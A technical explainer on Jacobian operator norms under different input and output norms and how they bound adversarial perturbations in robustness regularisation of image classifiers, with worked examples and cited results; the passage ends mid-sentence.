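# Operator norms of Jacobians under different input and output norms, and their use in robustness regularisation

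## Background: what a Jacobian norm measures

The Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The Jacobian's operator norm is the largest factor by which the network, to a first-order approximation, magnifies a small change in its input. This factor depends on the norms used to measure the changes in the input and the output, so one Jacobian has many operator norms. Researchers who want image classifiers and similar networks to withstand tampering estimate such a norm and often add it to the training loss to keep it small. This is a form of robustness regularisation.

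Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the network give a wrong answer. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues were the first to document them systematically, and that in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them largely to the nearly linear behaviour of networks with very many inputs. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) cites attack success rates approaching 100% even against state-of-the-art architectures. The ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) are trained and tested under a typical limit on the attacker, who can change each colour value of each pixel by at most 4/255, or four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

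*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) defines the robustness of a classifier at an input x as the size of the smallest perturbation δ for which x + δ receives a different class. Finding that δ exactly is NP-hard for general ReLU networks, so an exact search is impractical on large ones. The Jacobian makes the problem easier by providing a linear approximation of the network near x.

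### The first-order approximation

Let the network f turn n inputs into m outputs. Its Jacobian J at x then has m rows, one per output, and n columns, one per input, and the entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

Where f is differentiable, the error of this formula shrinks faster than δ does. ReLU networks satisfy something much stronger. A ReLU unit computes max(0, t): it passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so at any given input it amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of matrix products and constant shifts. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write the Jacobian of such a network with L layers as

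J = W_L Φ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Φ_1 W_1,

where the W are the weight matrices and each Φ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which units of a layer are on at x. Within the region around x where that record stays the same, the approximation sign becomes an equals sign. The region is a polytope, a body with flat sides, and each side is a place where some unit switches.

Take as a running example a network with four inputs and two outputs:

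f₁(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)  and  f₂(x) = 3 · max(0, x₁).

At x = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) both units are on, the output is (1, 0.9), and the Jacobian J has rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0). If x₁ falls by 0.1, the linear approximation based on J gives (0.9, 0.6), which is the true output. If x₁ falls by 0.4 instead, the approximation gives (0.6, −0.3), but the true output is (0.6, 0) because the second unit has switched off.

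In ordinary networks, the region where the linear approximation is exact is small. Croce and colleagues drew these regions for two networks with one hidden layer, one with 100 units and 128 training points, the other with 1,024 units trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. They concluded that normal training leaves the regions too small for any meaningful guarantee. The approximation can still be good outside the region, since switching one unit among thousands may have little effect. Roth and colleagues tested this on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. They moved the input in random and adversarial directions and measured the distance between the last hidden layer's true activations and the linear prediction. Networks trained on adversarial examples, or with a penalty on the Jacobian's size, stayed close to linear up to about the perturbation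 size used in training. The normally trained network departed from linearity at much smaller perturbations. The Jacobian at x is therefore a poorer guide to behaviour across a neighbourhood of x in normally trained networks, which most need regularisation, than in networks already trained for robustness.

### Three norms and their duals

The ℓ_p norm of a vector v, for p from 1 upwards, is

‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^{1/p}.

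The three most important cases are the ℓ_1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute entries, the ℓ_2 norm, which is Euclidean length, and the ℓ_∞ norm, which is the limit as p grows and equals the largest absolute entry. The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors with norm at most 1, and its shape shows which changes count as small under that norm. In three dimensions the ℓ_2 ball is round, the ℓ_∞ ball is a cube, and the ℓ_1 ball is an octahedron with its corners on the axes. In n dimensions the ℓ_1 ball has 2n corners, each with one coordinate equal to ±1 and the rest equal to 0. The ℓ_∞ ball has 2ⁿ corners, each with every coordinate equal to ±1.

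For any vector v with n entries, ‖v‖_∞ ≤ ‖v‖_2 ≤ ‖v‖_1 ≤ n‖v‖_∞, and the gaps can be large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and a perturbation that moves every one of them by 4/255 has an ℓ_∞ norm of about 0.016, an ℓ_2 norm of about 6.1 and an ℓ_1 norm of about 2,361. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, compare an ℓ_∞ ball of radius ε with an ℓ_1 ball with the same centre. Neither ball contains the other exactly when the ℓ_1 radius lies strictly between ε and nε.

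Now suppose an output changes by zᵀv when the input changes by v, where z is a row of the Jacobian. The most that a v of unit ℓ_p norm can achieve is the dual norm of z. Hölder's inequality identifies it:

|zᵀv| ≤ ‖v‖_p ‖z‖_{p*},  where 1/p + 1/p* = 1.

The number p* is the conjugate exponent of p. The conjugate of 2 is 2, while 1 and ∞ are conjugate to each other. For p = ∞ the proof takes one line: zᵀv is at most the sum of |z_i||v_i|, and replacing every |v_i| by the largest of them gives ‖v‖_∞‖z‖_1. The inequality is tight for every p, so the dual of ℓ_p is ℓ_{p*}. Roth and colleagues derive the input direction that attains it, with all operations applied entry by entry:

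v = sign(z) · |z|^{p*−1} / ‖z‖_{p*}^{p*−1}.

With p = 2, this is z scaled to unit length. With p = ∞, it is the vector of signs of z. In the limiting case p = 1, its only nonzero entry is at the position where z is largest in absolute value, and if several positions tie, any of them can be chosen.

In the example, the row (3, 0, 0, 0) has dual norm 3 for all three values of p, because only one input affects that output. The row (1, 1, 1, 1) has dual norm 1 against ℓ_1 perturbations, 2 against ℓ_2 and 4 against ℓ_∞. Its output is therefore less sensitive than the other output under ℓ_2 but more sensitive under ℓ_∞.

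Hölder's inequality also gives the distance from x within which the linear formula is exact. To switch a first-layer unit whose input is wᵀx + b, a perturbation δ must satisfy wᵀδ = −(wᵀx + b), so its ℓ_p norm must be at least |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖_{p*}. Croce and colleagues prove that the smallest such ratio over all units is the exact ℓ_p distance from x to the edge of its region. For a unit in a deeper layer, w and b are the coefficients of the affine map from the network's input to that unit's input within the region. In the example, the two units have inputs 1 and 0.3. The distances are 1/2 and 0.3 under ℓ_2, so the second unit switches first, but they are 1/4 and 0.3 under ℓ_∞, so the first unit switches first.

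### The p→q norm

A network with several outputs needs a norm for the output change too. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues study the resulting quantity for general matrices in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (2018):

‖J‖_{p→q} = max ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1.

Here p specifies the input norm and q the output norm. A vector v that attains the maximum is called a maximiser, and its direction changes the linearised network's output the most. Scaling gives ‖Jδ‖_q ≤ ‖J‖_{p→q} ‖δ‖_p for every δ, so to first order, an attacker confined to an ℓ_p ball of radius ε can change the output by at most ε‖J‖_{p→q} in the ℓ_q norm. J maps the ℓ_p unit ball to a convex set in output space, and the p→q norm is the radius of the smallest ℓ_q ball centred at the origin that contains this set.

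When p = q = 2, the maximum is the largest singular value of J, also known as the spectral norm. The squared length of Jv is ‖Jv‖_2² = vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix JᵀJ is symmetric and has perpendicular unit eigenvectors e₁, …, e_n with eigenvalues σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … ≥ 0, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of J. Any unit vector v can be written as c₁e₁ + … + c_n e_n, where the squares of the c_i sum to 1. Then ‖Jv‖_2² = c₁²σ₁² + … + c_n²σ_n², which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It cannot exceed σ₁², and it equals σ₁² when v = e₁.

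Every p→q norm has a twin on the transposed matrix. By the definition of the dual norm, ‖Jv‖_q is the maximum of uᵀJv over vectors u with ‖u‖_{q*} = 1. Put that into the definition, exchange the order of the two maxima, and read the result from the other end:

‖J‖_{p→q} = max_v max_u uᵀJv = max_u max_v vᵀ(Jᵀu) = max_u ‖Jᵀu‖_{p*} = ‖Jᵀ‖_{q*→p*}.

Bhattiprolu and colleagues give this argument. For the running example matrix J, take p = ∞ and q = 2. If the entries of v lie between −1 and 1, the first output changes by at most 4 and the second by at most 3. The vector v = (1, 1, 1, 1) reaches both limits, so the ∞→2 norm is the length of (4, 3), which is 5. The corresponding norm for Jᵀ is the 2→1 norm. For u = (u₁, u₂), the ℓ_1 norm of Jᵀu is |u₁ + 3u₂| + 3|u₁|, which is at most 4|u₁| + 3|u₂|. Its maximum over unit vectors is also 5, reached at u = (0.8, 0.6).

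By duality, any method for computing the operator norm under one pair of norms also works for a second pair. Both can still be hard to compute, and only some choices of p and q have a closed form.

### Spectral and Frobenius norms of the example

The singular values of J are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, which here is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (4, 3) and (3, 9). Its trace is 13 and its determinant is 27, so the eigenvalues solve λ² − 13λ + 27 = 0 and equal (13 ± √61)/2, about 10.405 and 2.595. The spectral norm is √10.405 ≈ 3.23. The maximiser is roughly (0.974, 0.132, 0.132, 0.132), with most of its weight on the first input, which affects both outputs. J maps it to about (1.37, 2.92).

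The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of the matrix's entries taken as one long list, which here is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 9) = √13 ≈ 3.61. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, because the trace of JJᵀ is both the sum of the squared entries of J and the sum of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, 10.405 + 2.595. Roth and colleagues mistakenly describe it in passing as the sum of all singular values, which is the nuclear norm, about 4.84 for this matrix.

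The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and it is not an ℓ_p→ℓ_q operator norm for any p and q. A matrix whose only non-zero row is z has p→q norm ‖z‖_{p*} and Frobenius norm ‖z‖_2, and these agree for every z only if p = 2. Matrices with a single non-zero column likewise require q = 2. But the 2→2 norm is the spectral norm, which is 3.23 for the running matrix, while the Frobenius norm is 3.61.

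The squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs, n, is the mean of ‖Jv‖_2² over unit vectors v drawn uniformly at random. In the example, the root-mean-square stretch is √(13/4) ≈ 1.80, a little over half the worst case. With many inputs, the gap can be much larger. If a Jacobian with 150,528 inputs has only one non-zero singular value, a typical random direction produces about 1/388 of the worst-case change. This partly explains why networks that tolerate random noise can still fail badly under adversarial perturbations of the same Euclidean size.

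### Notation that misleads

Roth and colleagues write the p→q operator norm as ‖J‖_{p,q}. In much of matrix analysis, the same symbol means an entrywise norm, which takes the ℓ_p norm of each column and then the ℓ_q norm of the results. For the running matrix, the entrywise (2,1) norm is the sum of the column lengths, √10 + 1 + 1 + 1 ≈ 6.16, while the 2→1 operator norm is √19 ≈ 4.36. When p = q = 2, the entrywise norm is the Frobenius norm and the operator norm is the spectral norm.

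Papers also differ in what p and q stand for. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) uses q for the input norm and p for the output norm. Croce and colleagues use q for the conjugate exponent of p, so their ‖·‖_q in a denominator is the dual of the attacker's norm, not a norm on the outputs.

Errors caused by the Jacobian's layout are harder to spot. Some code stores J with one row per input and one column per output, so every formula that mentions rows applies to columns instead. Roth and colleagues extract the matrix in this layout to measure singular values, which is harmless because transposition leaves them unchanged. Transposition can change other norms. When rows are outputs, the 2→∞ norm is the largest Euclidean length of a row, which is 3 for the running matrix. The same line of code on the transposed array returns √10 ≈ 3.16, which is the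 1→2 norm. A test that checks only the largest absolute row sum would miss the mistake on this matrix, because the largest absolute row and column sums are both 4.

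## Choosing the input norm to match the attacker

The input norm in ‖J‖_{p→q} encodes an assumption about the attacker. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make to an input, usually an ℓ_p ball of radius ε, and a Jacobian penalty limits the attacker's first-order effect most directly when it uses the same p. Much of the published work on CIFAR-10 uses three such balls. Each image has 3,072 input values between 0 and 1, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) describes 8/255 for ℓ_∞, 0.5 for ℓ_2 and 12 for ℓ_1 as the standard radii.

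### The best perturbation under each norm

The formula given earlier for the v that maximises zᵀv, where z is the gradient of one output, follows from a budgeting argument. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the attacker's budget is the limit that |v₁|^p + … + |v_n|^p may not exceed 1. Increasing |v_i| by a tiny amount t gains t|z_i| and costs tp|v_i|^{p−1} of the budget. At the best v, the ratio of gain to cost is the same for every input, since otherwise the attacker could do better by moving some budget from one input to another. It follows that

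|v_i| is proportional to |z_i|^{1/(p−1)},

and each v_i has the sign of z_i. This matches the formula, because 1/(p−1) equals p* − 1.

The exponent is 1 at p = 2, so the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the changes to the inputs become more equal in size, until only the signs of the gradient matter. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates entirely on the input with the largest gradient.

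On a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ_∞ perturbation shifts every colour value up or down by eight steps on the 0–255 scale, which produces a faint grain of uniform strength. The ℓ_2 perturbation also produces grain, but its strength varies with the gradient. With an ℓ_2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change each colour value by about 2.3 steps across the whole image, or by about 74 steps in a single pixel.

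The ℓ_1 attacker would ideally change one colour value by 12, but no value can move by more than 1, so using the whole budget means changing at least 12 values. The budget is enough to turn eight mid-grey pixels black or white. Practical ℓ_1 attacks also change several values at once. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use an ℓ_1 attack that steps along the k largest gradient entries and then projects the result back onto the ball. Their ℓ_2 attack steps along the scaled gradient, and their ℓ_∞ attack steps along the gradient's signs.

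In the running example, J has rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0). If the penalty measures the largest change in any single output (q = ∞), the choice of p determines which output it acts on. With p = 2 the norm is 3, from the second row, but with p = ∞ it is 4, from the first. If training halves the entry 3, the 2→∞ norm falls to 2, while the ∞→∞ norm stays at 4. A developer who monitored only the 2→∞ norm would see it fall by a third, although the worst case under an ℓ_∞ attack had not changed.

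### Converting between norms

A bound for one attacker always implies some bound for another. If a < b, then for every vector v with n entries

‖v‖_b ≤ ‖v‖_a ≤ n^{1/a − 1/b} ‖v‖_b.

The left inequality is an equality when v has a single non-zero entry, and the right one is an equality when all its entries have the same absolute value. The ℓ_2 norm can therefore be up to √n times the ℓ_∞ norm, where √n is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. For each of the three standard balls, the following table gives the largest size of a perturbation in each norm. Its last row takes into account that no colour value can change by more than 1.

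| Ball | Largest ℓ_∞ size | Largest ℓ_2 size | Largest ℓ_1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| ℓ_2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ_1, radius 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

None of the three balls contains another, so robustness inside one guarantees nothing about all of the next.

The same factors apply to operator norms. For any output norm,

‖J‖_{2→q} ≤ ‖J‖_{∞→q} ≤ √n ‖J‖_{2→q}.

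In the running example with q = 2, the spectral norm is 3.23 and the ∞→2 norm is 5, below the upper limit of 6.45. With thousands of inputs, the range between the limits is much wider, so a small spectral norm can still allow a large ℓ_∞ effect. For example, a network with 3,072 inputs and one output has a spectral norm of 1 if its gradient has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, and also if every entry is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. An ℓ_∞ attacker with radius 8/255 can change the output by 0.031 in the first case and by 1.74 in the second.

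A developer could still limit the ℓ_∞ effect by making the spectral norm small enough for the worst case. Keeping the change below 0.1 would require a spectral norm of at most 0.057. The first network would then have to become about 17 times less sensitive, even though its change was already well below 0.1. Penalising the gradient's ℓ_1 norm, which is dual to the attacker's ℓ_∞ norm, avoids this unnecessary reduction.

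Yan and colleagues use such conversions to prove a guarantee against all three attackers. They bound how fast the classifier's margin, the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival, can change per unit of ℓ_2 distance. They multiply this bound by √n for the ℓ_∞ attacker and leave it unchanged for the other two. At the standard radii, this treats the attackers as ℓ_2 attackers with radii of 1.74, 0.5 and 12, so the ℓ_1 attacker is the hardest to guarantee against. Using the fact that pixels lie in [0, 1] would cut the 12 to 3.46, because ‖δ‖_2² ≤ ‖δ‖_1‖δ‖_∞ and ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 1.

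### Dependence on the number of inputs

Random networks come close to the worst-case factor of √n. Consider a linear function wᵀx whose n weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, a common way to initialise a layer. The ℓ_2 norm of w is then close to 1 for any n, while its ℓ_1 norm is about 0.8√n, which is 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 310 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The output has a typical size of ‖x‖_2/√n, which does not grow with the resolution. An ℓ_∞ attacker with a fixed radius can therefore change the output more as images get larger, although the spectral norm stays about the same.

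*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, for convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient step of bounded ℓ_2 length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95, however large the input is. Since the length of a typical image grows like √n, the step is only about 1/√n of the image's length. For a random linear function, no attacker can change the sign with a much smaller perturbation.

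A simplified version of their proof, which follows the gradient continuously, needs only three facts. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in absolute value, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of the input. The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that ball, so moving downhill for a distance 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to turn a positive output negative.

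The theorem concerns untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it extends to ReLU. Training can change the relationship, and a linear example shows that adding inputs doesn't always make a classifier less robust. If we replace each pixel of an image with four identical copies and divide its weight equally among them, the classifier gives the same outputs. The ℓ_2 norm of its weights halves, but their ℓ_1 norm is unchanged, so an ℓ_∞ attacker gains nothing from the extra inputs. The damage at higher resolution therefore depends on how the weights scale as inputs are added.

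### The exact result for linear models

For linear models, a norm penalty can be exactly the same thing as robustness to a norm-bounded attacker. Roth and colleagues recount a result from Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2018) on linear regression. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training examples, y the targets and w the weights, so that the errors are r = y − Xw. An attacker adds a matrix Δ to the whole data set, subject to ‖Δ‖_{p→q} ≤ λ. Then

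max_Δ ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖_q = ‖y − Xw‖_q + λ‖w‖_p.

The left side cannot exceed the right, because the triangle inequality gives ‖r − Δw‖_q ≤ ‖r‖_q + ‖Δw‖_q, and the definition of the operator norm gives ‖Δw‖_q ≤ λ‖w‖_p. When r is not zero, the attacker reaches this limit with the rank-one matrix

Δ = −λ r vᵀ / ‖r‖_q,

where v has unit ℓ_{p*} norm and satisfies vᵀw = ‖w‖_p. This Δ pushes every prediction further from its target, in proportion to the existing error. Roth and colleagues omit the minus sign, without which Δ would shrink the errors unless λ were large.

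When q = ∞, the limit on Δ lets each example move by at most λ in the ℓ_{p*} norm, which is the dual of the norm in the penalty ‖w‖_p. For instance, an attacker who can change every feature of every example by up to λ corresponds exactly to a penalty of λ times the ℓ_1 norm of the weights.

Classification is slightly different because the attack's effect appears inside the loss function. For a linear classifier with score wᵀx + b and label +1 or −1, the margin is the label times the score, and an ℓ_p attacker with radius ε reduces it by exactly ε‖w‖_{p*}. Under the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), this reduction adds the full ε‖w‖_{p*} to the loss of an example whose margin is at most 1, but nothing if the margin exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖_{p*}. An ordinary penalty adds the same amount in both cases. Roth and colleagues credit Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) with an equivalence of this kind for support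 vector machines.

All these arguments rely on the weights w staying the same wherever the attacker moves the input. In a deep network, the Jacobian takes the place of w, and it changes with the input. Suppose the network from the running example receives x = (−0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3). The second unit is off, so the second row of the Jacobian is zero, and a penalty computed at x measures no sensitivity in that output. An ℓ_∞ attacker with radius 0.2 can raise the first input to 0.1, which switches the unit on and raises the output from 0 to 0.3.

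Roth and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the whole ε-ball lies in a region where no unit switches. They then prove that adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has perturbed, is equivalent to a penalty on the p→q norm for p and q in {1, 2, ∞}. The proof also requires the attack to maximise the ℓ_q change in the logits, which are the class scores before the softmax, in the limit of very long steps. In ordinary networks the ball usually crosses many boundaries between such regions. Roth and colleagues found that the largest singular value of a normally trained network's Jacobian became large a short distance from test images. It stayed low in networks trained on adversarial examples or with a spectral penalty at the data points, so the equivalence is a better approximation for those networks.

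### How robustness carries over to other norms

The best evidence on transfer between norms comes from adversarial training. It bears only indirectly on Jacobian penalties, which match adversarial training only to the extent that the network is locally linear. Yan and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11.2 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 against different attackers. They tested each version at the standard radii with ten steps of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. The table gives their results, in per cent, for the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent. The last column is the union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

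| Attacker in training | No attack | ℓ_∞ | ℓ_2 | ℓ_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ | 78.60 | 45.81 | 58.20 | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| ℓ_2 | 87.58 | 25.91 | 65.53 | 25.00 | 20.52 |
| ℓ_1 | 84.08 | 17.10 | 59.15 | 53.05 | 17.10 |
| ℓ_∞ and ℓ_1 | 79.21 | 40.84 | 64.86 | 52.15 | 40.37 |

Training against ℓ_∞ alone gives the network almost no robustness to ℓ_1 attacks, and training against ℓ_1 alone also transfers poorly to ℓ_∞. Dual norms may explain why. To first order, the ℓ_∞ attacker's effect is 8/255 times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the ℓ_1 attacker's is 12 times the largest absolute entry. If the gradient has k equal non-zero entries, the ℓ_1 attacker is stronger whenever k is below 382, about an eighth of the inputs. Training against ℓ_∞ can succeed by concentrating the gradient on a few inputs, which ℓ_1 attacks can exploit. Yan and colleagues did not measure how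 concentrated the gradients were, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The high ℓ_2 accuracy in the last row has a firmer explanation. The network never encountered ℓ_2 attacks in training, yet it scores within a point of the network that trained on nothing else. For any gradient z, ‖z‖_2² ≤ ‖z‖_1‖z‖_∞. The stronger of an ℓ_1 attacker with radius ε_1 and an ℓ_∞ attacker with radius ε_∞ can therefore change a linear function by at least √(ε_1 ε_∞) ‖z‖_2. At the standard radii the square root is 0.61, so together the two attackers cover an ℓ_2 attacker with a radius of up to 0.61, and the standard ℓ_2 radius is only 0.5. By duality the same holds for a network with several outputs:

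‖J‖_{2→q}² ≤ ‖J‖_{1→q} ‖J‖_{∞→q}.

A developer who does not know which attacker to expect could control the 1→q and ∞→q norms, which would also bound the 2→q norm.

Jiang and Singh found that training without ℓ_2 attacks gave lower ℓ_2 accuracy than training with them when the ℓ_2 radius exceeded this limit. They compared Croce and Hein's E-AT, which trains only on ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ attacks, with MAX, which trains on the worst of the ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ attacks. At an ℓ_2 radius of 0.5, E-AT had the higher ℓ_2 accuracy, 67.5% against 66.0%. At a radius of 1.5, it reached only 25.5%, while MAX reached 35.7%.

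Jiang and Singh identify ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ as the pair with the main trade-off at the standard radii, and say they chose it by comparing the balls' volumes. But in 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ_2 ball of radius 0.5 has a far larger volume than an ℓ_1 ball of radius 12, so this criterion would have selected ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞. The transfer results are a better reason for their choice.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes pairs of perturbation types whose constraints are so incompatible that improving robustness to one necessarily reduces robustness to the other. The standard ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ balls seem to conflict only moderately. In Yan and colleagues' results, joint training lowers ℓ_∞ accuracy by about five points and ℓ_1 accuracy by one point, compared with training against each attacker alone. Training order also matters. When Jiang and Singh continued training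 an ℓ_∞-trained network on ℓ_1 examples, it lost much of its ℓ_∞ robustness within one pass through the data.

Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, counters this loss with a term that pulls the network's predictions on ℓ_1 examples towards its predictions on the ℓ_∞ examples it classifies correctly. It also mixes in parameter updates from ordinary training. On PreActResNet-18, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, against 44.0% for MAX and 40.1% for training on the average of the three attacks. The lead over MAX is no larger than the variation between training runs. RAMP made a bigger difference when fine-tuning an ImageNet transformer already robust to ℓ_∞. Its union accuracy was 29.1%, against 23.4% for E-AT, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 2.4 points lower.

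Later methods have added modest gains. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) connected an ℓ_1-trained and an ℓ_∞-trained network by a curve through parameter space and tested networks along it on CIFAR-100. Robustness to ℓ_1 was strongest near one end and robustness to ℓ_∞ near the other, while ℓ_2 robustness peaked at two places in between. They then combined layers from several of these networks and trained a router to choose among them for each input. The combination beat the better of two earlier methods, neither of which was RAMP, by 2.37 points of union accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

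Architecture also affects transfer. When Yan and colleagues trained ViT-B, a vision transformer, against ℓ_∞ alone, it reached 32.59% under the ℓ_1 attack and 30.97% under ℓ_∞. Two wide convolutional networks with the same training and optimiser stayed near 8% under ℓ_1, like the smaller one. For ten models on the public RobustBench leaderboard, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case accuracy across norms that is on average 23.5 points below the accuracy under ℓ_∞ alone. The ℓ_∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ_1 attacks.

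## Choosing the output norm: logits, margins or loss

The output norm should measure the change the developer wants to prevent. For a classifier, that is a change in the predicted class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, so a perturbation can replace class c with class j only if it reduces the margin f_c − f_j to zero. The logits can change a lot without affecting the prediction.

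### A bound on the margin

The margin is the dot product of the logits with a vector a that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the logits by Jδ and the margin by aᵀJδ. If δ has ℓ_p norm at most ε, Hölder's inequality in output space gives

|aᵀJδ| ≤ ‖a‖_{q*} ‖Jδ‖_q ≤ 2^{1/q*} · ε · ‖J‖_{p→q}.

The factor 2^{1/q*} is the ℓ_{q*} norm of a, which has two entries of size 1.

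Suppose a linear two-class classifier has the running matrix as its Jacobian, with rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0), and the attacker is ℓ_∞ with ε = 1. As before, the perturbation (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the two outputs by 4 and 3, the largest changes possible, which gives the following norms and bounds.

| Output norm | ‖J‖_{∞→q} | Factor | Bound on the margin change |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
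| q = 2 | 5 | √2 | 7.07 |
| q = ∞ | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The true maximum is only 5, because the margin's gradient is the difference between the rows, (−2, 1, 1, 1), which has ℓ_1 norm 5.

With two classes, q = 1 always gives the smallest of these bounds, because ‖y‖_1 ≤ 2^{1/q*}‖y‖_q for any vector y with two entries. With many classes, the order can reverse. Suppose a perturbation raises 500 logits by 1 and lowers another 500 by 1. No margin changes by more than 2. The q = ∞ bound, 2‖y‖_∞, is exactly 2, but the q = 2 bound, √2‖y‖_2, is about 45, and the q = 1 bound, ‖y‖_1, is 1,000. For a classifier with hundreds of classes, q = ∞ is therefore usually the safer choice.

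### Removing harmless changes

The bounds in the example are loose because they include changes that the two logits share. The perturbation (1, 1, 1, 1) attains the operator norm for all three values of q, but it raises the logits by 4 and 3, so the margin changes by 1. The most damaging perturbation is (−1, 1, 1, 1), which changes the logits by 2 and −3 and the margin by 5. A penalty on any of the three operator norms would act on the network's response to the first perturbation, although the second changes the margin five times as much.

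Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the predicted class nor the softmax probabilities. If that number is a function g(x) of the input, every row of J gains the gradient of g, so the operator norm can become arbitrarily large without any change in the classifier's predictions.

To avoid this, we can take the norm of the logit differences instead. Let D be the matrix with one row for each rival class j, with 1 in position c and −1 in position j. The rows of DJ are the margin gradients ∇f_c − ∇f_j, and

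‖DJ‖_{p→∞} = max over j of ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_{p*}.

This is exactly the largest first-order change in any margin per unit of perturbation. For the running matrix and an ℓ_∞ attacker, it is 5.

A rival far behind the predicted class is less dangerous than a close one, so each margin gradient should also be compared with the size of its margin. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that produces a tie has ℓ_p norm

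min over j of (f_c − f_j) / ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_{p*}.

In the example network at x = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the logits are 1 and 0.9, so the ℓ_∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.1/5 = 0.02. The perturbation δ = (0.02, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02) has this size and makes both logits 0.96. The three operator-norm bounds guarantee robustness only up to 0.0143, 0.0141 and 0.0125.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, extend this formula to nonlinear classifiers. They write the change in a margin as an integral of its derivative along the straight line from x to x + δ, and apply Hölder's inequality at each point of the line. Let L_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_{p*} within an ℓ_p ball of radius R around x. Then no perturbation smaller than

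min( R, min over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j(R) )

can change the prediction. The guarantee cannot exceed R because L_j(R) covers only the gradients inside the ball. A larger R raises this limit but may also raise L_j(R), so Hein and Andriushchenko choose the R that gives the largest guarantee.

They also compare this bound with one that limits each logit's gradient separately. By the triangle inequality, ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖ is at most ‖∇f_c‖ + ‖∇f_j‖, so small individual gradients imply a stable margin. The converse is false, because two logits with large but nearly identical gradients also have a stable margin. In the example, the separate bounds add up to 4 + 3 = 7, while the difference has norm 5.

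### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

For training, Hein and Andriushchenko propose a penalty on the same differences, which they call cross-Lipschitz regularisation. With n training examples and K classes, it is

Ω = (1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_{l,m} ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖_2².

Adding the same function to every logit changes neither Ω nor the cross-entropy loss. If J₀ is the Jacobian after subtracting its average row from every row, expanding the squares in Ω shows that each example contributes (2/K)‖J₀‖_F² to the average. For the running matrix, J₀ has rows (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the contribution is 3.5.

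The penalty only approximates the quantity in the guarantee. It uses the ℓ_2 norm whatever norm the attacker uses, it evaluates gradients only at the training points, and it averages over all pairs of classes, although the guarantee depends on the wrong class that is easiest to reach. With ten classes, 36 of the 45 pairs compare two wrong classes.

An ordinary Frobenius penalty may end up with nearly the same result. If r is the average row of J, then

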